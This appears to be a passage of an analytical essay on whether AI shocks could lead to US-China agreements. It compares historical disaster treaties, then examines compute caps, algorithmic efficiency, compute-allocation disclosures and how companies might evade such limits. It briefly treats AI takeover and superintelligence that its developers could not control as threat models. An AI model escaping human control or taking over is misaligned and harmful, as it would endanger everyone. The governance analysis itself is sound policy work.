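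In the same speech, Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing until August and invited President Reagan to meet him, perhaps in Hiroshima, to agree on a test ban. Reagan did not accept. The speech led to a convention on warnings within five months, but a comprehensive test ban took another ten years and has still not taken effect. Both proposals followed the same shock, but the test ban would have restricted weapons programmes that the American government wanted to continue.

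An AI version of the warning convention looks achievable, because it would turn the September channel into a definite duty to report. But an AI incident would be easier to conceal than Chernobyl, which sent radioactive dust across the Soviet border within two days. A company or government might hide an incident that stayed inside its own computers. Reports would be most reliable for incidents whose effects had already reached other countries.

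### Disasters that led to less

Chernobyl may give too hopeful a picture of what disasters achieve. Studies that choose their cases from disasters followed by agreements can find conditions that the cases share, but not whether the same conditions were present when governments failed to agree. It helps to include shocks with slow or weak results:

| Shock | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
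| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention on lifeboats, radio watches and ice patrols | 21 months |
| Gas leak at Bhopal, India, December 1984 | Labour convention on major industrial accidents | 8½ years |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, limiting chemicals that destroy ozone | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on warning and assistance | 5 months |
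| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Binding UN resolution against financing terrorism | 17 days |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Non-binding declaration on reactor safety | 47 months |
| Covid-19, declared an emergency in January 2020 | Pandemic agreement | Over 5 years |

The number of deaths does not predict the speed of the response. Covid-19 killed millions, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them to a later annex. Those rules affect which countries and companies would benefit in the next pandemic, so they were harder to settle than general promises to prepare.

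Fukushima is the best comparison with Chernobyl, since both were reactor accidents and governments could again work through the IAEA. They also had an existing treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Switzerland proposed to amend to require safety improvements at existing reactors as well as new ones. The United States, Russia and others opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 governments settled for a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. An existing organisation and a recent disaster were not enough to secure a binding rule that would have imposed large costs on countries with many old reactors.

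The Montreal Protocol is the strongest evidence that a shock can be followed by limits on the main activity. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. But governments had begun negotiating before the ozone hole became known, and scientists had not yet proved what caused it when the protocol was agreed in September 1987. The chemical industry also expected to sell substitutes. Some of those turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them.

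A country that gave up advanced AI for military or economic use would have no comparable substitute. This is a serious reason to doubt that a large AI shock would produce a Montreal Protocol for AI, at least while the American and Chinese governments believe that the more capable system wins. Trump expressed this belief when he said, in a remark Lonergan quotes, that "whoever wins AI wins." China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

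### Narrow results again, or deeper ones

One forecast is that a larger AI shock would again produce narrow agreements. After a disaster, leaders need to show quickly that they have acted, so they tend to choose proposals that are already drafted and require little sacrifice from either side. For AI, these might include a list of reportable incidents, a promise of mutual help, a firmer rule on human control of weapons or shared methods for testing models. Most of the evidence from 1963, Chernobyl and 2026 fits this forecast.

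The opposite forecast, published by Chatham House, a London research institute, in March 2026, is that a severe shock would make deep cooperation possible. The theoretical argument for this is good. Leaders decide what to refuse today by weighing the danger of AI against the advantage of being ahead, and a disaster could change both estimates. The mild shocks so far are weak evidence against the forecast, because they gave leaders little reason to reconsider.

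Coe and Vaynman's condition for an agreement without inspectors helps to show when the argument works. Suppose a shock changes only S, the two countries' savings from an agreement, and G, the gain from successful cheating, while the other values stay as they were in the earlier example:

| | S | G | Attempts the rival must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 10 | 40 | 22% |
| An accident makes an agreement twice as valuable | 20 | 40 | 6% |
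| A sudden advance doubles both values | 20 | 80 | 28% |
| A sudden advance doubles S and quadruples G | 20 | 160 | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the kind of shock matters. An accident that convinced both governments they could not control their own systems would make an agreement easier to sustain. A sudden advance might frighten them just as much, but it could also show how much a country could gain by being first, which could make cheating more tempting and an agreement harder to reach.

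If terrorists used AI to kill many people, the United States and China would have a common enemy and could act together quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every country to make financing terrorism a crime. China said in September 2026 that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI". But such an agreement would restrict other people's access to dangerous systems, while the two governments could keep building their own. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during their own arms race.

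If either government believed that the other had caused the harm, even a narrow agreement would be less likely. In 1960, the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane prevented a nuclear test ban that was nearly ready. A government that suspected an attack might also refuse to share the evidence needed to prove that the harm was accidental, since that evidence could expose weaknesses in its computers.

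Deep cooperation is therefore possible after a severe shock, but only some shocks would favour it. The best case would be a clear accident that damaged both countries, or nearly did, and that neither could blame on the other or see as evidence of a promising weapon. Fear would still have to last until negotiators finished. American concern about nuclear war, for example, had faded by 1965.

### If leaders have only days

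A third forecast is that the important decisions would come within days, before any treaty could be negotiated. This could happen if an AI system were spreading through computer networks, or if one government learned that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Even the fastest precedents took longer. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, and the ten-day negotiation of the test ban followed five years of talks.

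Leaders can still coordinate without a treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis in less than two weeks through letters, public statements and a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev announced their cuts in short-range nuclear weapons eight days apart. Parallel announcements might also work for AI, with each government ordering its companies to stop a particular activity as long as the other did the same.

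Arrangements made quickly can go further than slowly negotiated treaties, because opponents have less time to organise. But they are also easy to abandon, as the Soviet Union showed when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The nuclear cuts of 1991 came when the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted fewer of those weapons. American and Chinese leaders in an AI race might instead use the few days after a crisis to restrict information, take control of their own companies or speed up their work in case the other side did not stop.

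Under this forecast, the narrow measures of 2026 look more useful than they do when compared with arms control treaties. A government cannot prepare a full agreement for every accident, but it can decide in advance who will respond on the channel, what evidence they may share and which activities it would be willing to pause. None of the published American or Chinese texts settles any of these points.

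## Whether an agreement could limit the main competition in AI

The measures the United States and China announced in 2026 left both countries free to build more capable AI systems. If a worse shock persuaded them to limit that competition, they would need to limit something countable, as SALT I did with launchers. The usual proposal is to cap training compute, the amount of calculation used to build an AI model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could detect them more easily than new research ideas.

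Gerard Smith's warning about "permitted channels" also applies to such a cap, because developers can improve their models in several ways that would not count toward the cap.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Better algorithms could weaken a compute cap much as MIRVs weakened the limit on launchers, because they get a more capable model out of the same number of operations. Researchers combine the two inputs into one quantity:

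effective compute = permitted compute × algorithmic efficiency

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper (Finke, 2026), assumes a fixed cap on training compute. Finke accepts that even a cap below the size of today's training runs would not pause AI development, because algorithms and data would keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, a developer that keeps to the cap has three times as much effective compute after one year and nine times as much after two.

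Current estimates of the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency are slightly above threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5 times a year, including improvements in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and in later stages of training. At that rate, a fixed cap on compute would allow about 12 times as much effective compute after two years and 43 times as much after three.

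Without a cap on training compute, developers would also benefit from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress, this growth multiplies effective compute by 17.5 a year, doubling it about every three months. With a fixed cap and the same algorithmic progress, it would double about every seven months. A cap would therefore restrict AI developers more than the 1972 freeze restricted the United States, which had already stopped adding launchers.

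Efficiency might grow more slowly under a cap, because many innovations help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360 times over a decade at the scale of 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times for tiny models of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Spread evenly over ten years, these figures give the first two rows below:

| Basis | Gain per year | After two years | After five years |
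|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny models | 1.35 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Models at 2023 scale | 2.25 | 5 | 58 |
| Illustrative tripling | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Estimate including later training | 3.5 | 12 | 525 |

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a model design that might raise efficiency by only 10 per cent in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A cap on compute between those two scales would deny developers most of the benefit. But any realistic cap would be far closer to the scale of 2023 models than to that of tiny ones.

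Researchers also need chips to try out new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as depending on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth of all compute would halve the pace of that progress. But a cap on the largest training run would not reduce the number of chips. A company that could no longer put its chips into one huge run might use them for thousands of small experiments, and its algorithms might then improve faster. That would be substitution caused by the agreement, an effect that critics of SALT I have had trouble proving.

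The estimate of 3.5 may already be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examines how well OpenAI's models predict code they have not seen. It found that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better algorithms both reduce this error, so the figure cannot be converted into a new efficiency rate.

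In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) suggests another, less alarming explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing at once. If that is right, the pace of discovery may not have changed much. But gains could then also pile up while large runs are on hold, so progress after a cap ended could be very fast.

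### Computing that a training cap would miss

A developer can also spend more computing on a finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and tend to do better on hard problems the longer they work. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this alternative.

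Something like this shift has already happened without an agreement. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that the best models' scores on a combined index of capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for the acceleration, and if gw is right, OpenAI was struggling to scale up pretraining at the time. A cap on all training compute would have covered part of the shift, since reasoning models need extra training by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), but not the extra computing they need each time someone uses them.

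Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. This lets a small training run reproduce some of the ability that came from a much larger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, under a cap that applied to everyone it would mostly help weaker developers catch up with existing models. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from.

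Distillation is a bigger problem when combined with long reasoning. A developer can let a model work on hard problems for a long time, train a new model on the best answers, and repeat the process. The computing used to produce the answers then helps improve the next model, but a narrow definition of training would not count it.

The closest equivalent of an underground nuclear test is a company's internal use of an unreleased AI model. Underground tests gave weapons designers information, and an unreleased model can also do some of the designers' work. If an agreement restricted only the release of new models, a company could keep its best model private and have it work on the next one. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research, though a shortage of computing for experiments might limit further gains. If research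 at twice the speed made algorithms improve twice as fast, efficiency would grow about 12-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. A fixed cap on compute would then allow 150 times as much effective compute after two years.

### Why a six-week delay might gain three days

A small real case shows how much can continue when one activity stops. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

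The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Using its own model, the group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while two to three days is the delay to dangerously capable AI, which may take several more models. Anthropic continued its other research. It could still test algorithms, improve existing models and use them to write code, and it could use the chips set aside for the run for other work. The delayed run will also start with better methods. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3.5 each year, six weeks of progress adds about 16 per cent, which recovers some of the lost time.

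Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week. Amodei's description can still be accurate from Anthropic's point of view. If rivals release better models in those six weeks, Anthropic could lose customers even though the date when AI as a whole becomes dangerous barely changes.

Anthropic's other promise might do more, though it looks smaller. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses this as far too little. Lifland rates the wait more favorably, estimating that if it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar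 work by about four weeks. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

A waiting period has more effect than a single late start because it applies to every new AI model and slows the process by which AI improves AI. These estimates are very uncertain and all come from one group's model, and that group wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. The large gap between the two measures' effects is still easier to trust than the exact number of days.

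### Proposals to close the gaps

The most ambitious proposal would limit algorithms as well as compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research towards superintelligence, because AI could keep improving through better algorithms if only compute were limited. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

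The treaty's cap is low, at about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. But if algorithms became 3.5 times more efficient each year, developers who kept to the cap could match R1's effective compute in about 13 months. Without the ban on research, the cap would soon do little to limit AI capabilities.

Governments would check the cap by locating existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and challenge inspections, and by tracking new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². The 16-chip limit would therefore prevent large secret runs, but not the medium-sized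 ones that the treaty is supposed to monitor. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the limit would have to fall to about two chips within two years to give the same assurance.

Research would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers, and look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitored. As AI does more of the research, the number of skilled people will become a worse measure of how much is being done. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so governments might be able to find large groups of them with the same methods they use to find training runs.

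The treaty would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that limits on running models would require more intrusive monitoring, and they want countries to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. The longer governments wait, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

Finke's paper concentrates on when to relax the limits. It recommends a fixed period during which a new international organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. It also recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building one could leave before it was finished.

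None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include START I and the ABM Treaty, specifies the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. Ending the cap on a set date would be easy to verify, but AI might not be safer by then. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might dispute its verdict, and companies would try to satisfy its conditions whether or not the risk had fallen. Finke defers to earlier work on how to check the cap itself, and expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

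A third approach would limit the whole research effort instead of individual training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing and classify it by purpose, including research that makes AI more capable, safety work and service to customers. The company would publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check the figures. In one example, the share for capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

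The scheme counts experiments, generating training data and any internal use of models that supports them as capability research, so it covers most of the activities that a cap on training would miss. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate something more lasting.

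A cap on the share of computing used for capability research would still let that research grow as a company's total computing grew. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent would at first reduce capability research by about three quarters. But if the company's total computing doubled every year, the research would be back to its old level in about two years. Companies could also misclassify their work. Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research might really be using 21 per cent.

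A company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on computers that auditors do not monitor, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Waiting periods have the same weakness, since someone has to check what a new model is doing. Lifland therefore wants companies to set up verified disclosures before governments decide on a limit. If these checks worked, governments could combine the limits. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours both a cap on research computing, for its immediate effect, and delays in using new models, for their long-term effect.

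Companies could instead limit what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the measure of prediction error that Cotra and Denain analysed. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. But Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in the later stages of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a complete system would have to account for these later gains.

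### What makes AI harder to limit than missiles

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that even where the technologies differ, the comparison can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

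Verification is one of those differences. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say they know of no physical measurement that would reveal whether an AI system is dangerous, whereas arms inspectors can rely on measurements such as neutron readings under the INF Treaty. Inspectors could count chips, much as countries used satellites to count silos. They could also estimate how much computing the chips had done, but they could not yet determine a model's abilities and intentions from its files. Detailed logs might help, but they would expose commercial and military secrets. The same trade-off between verification and secrecy limited inspections in the Cold War.

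AI also changes faster than missiles did. SALT I took 30 months to negotiate. If efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year during talks that long, a cap proposed on the first day would allow about 23 times as much effective compute by the time leaders signed it.

Commercial value may be the greatest obstacle to limiting competition in AI. Only governments bought MIRVs, so Nixon could have cancelled the American programme. AI companies sell their models to the public, and limits would threaten their revenue and investments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

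Private companies might also accept some limits more easily than weapons laboratories did. Dean and Larsen's plan would let them use more of their chips to serve paying customers, which would also be substitution, but into a less dangerous activity. In July 2026, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter did not commit the companies to anything, but it suggests that the AI industry would be less united against limits than a comparison with the arms industry implies.

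*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments also have leverage over AI because it depends on large amounts of computing, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. By contrast, the United States could not have stopped Soviet MIRVs by withholding parts.

The choice of limit would also affect which country gained. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China. An equal cap on training runs would remove much of the benefit of that lead. A cap on the share of computing that each company uses for research would largely preserve it, since both countries would cut in proportion. Each government could therefore propose the limit that suited it, as the superpowers did in 1970 with their rival proposals to ban MIRVs. One study in Hatz's review concludes that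 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

### A danger to the country that builds it

A MIRV might provoke an enemy, but it would not act against the country that built it. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would, because its developers would not know how to control it. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to limit its own development of superintelligence as well as its rival's.

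Suppose that being first is worth 10 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 0, and an uncontrolled AI is worth −100 to every country, whoever built it. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, a country that cheats while its rival holds back can expect 9 from success and −10 from disaster, for a total of −1. It would do better to keep the agreement, even if nobody could catch it cheating. If the chance is 1 per cent, the total is +8.9, so the country would gain by cheating and the agreement would need strict verification.

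But the danger alone does not make it sensible for one country to stop. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and the rival will build the system anyway, a country that holds back has an expected payoff of −14.5. Joining the race with an even chance of coming first raises that to about −7.8, assuming that the race itself does not make disaster more likely. So even a frightened government needs some assurance that its rival will stop too. Lifland makes a similar case for international coordination, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

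The numbers are invented, but the result depends on how large the risk from AI is, which is disputed. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, but concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If leaders accept his view, they have less reason to give up the advantages of being first, and any limit they do agree on will need much stricter checks.
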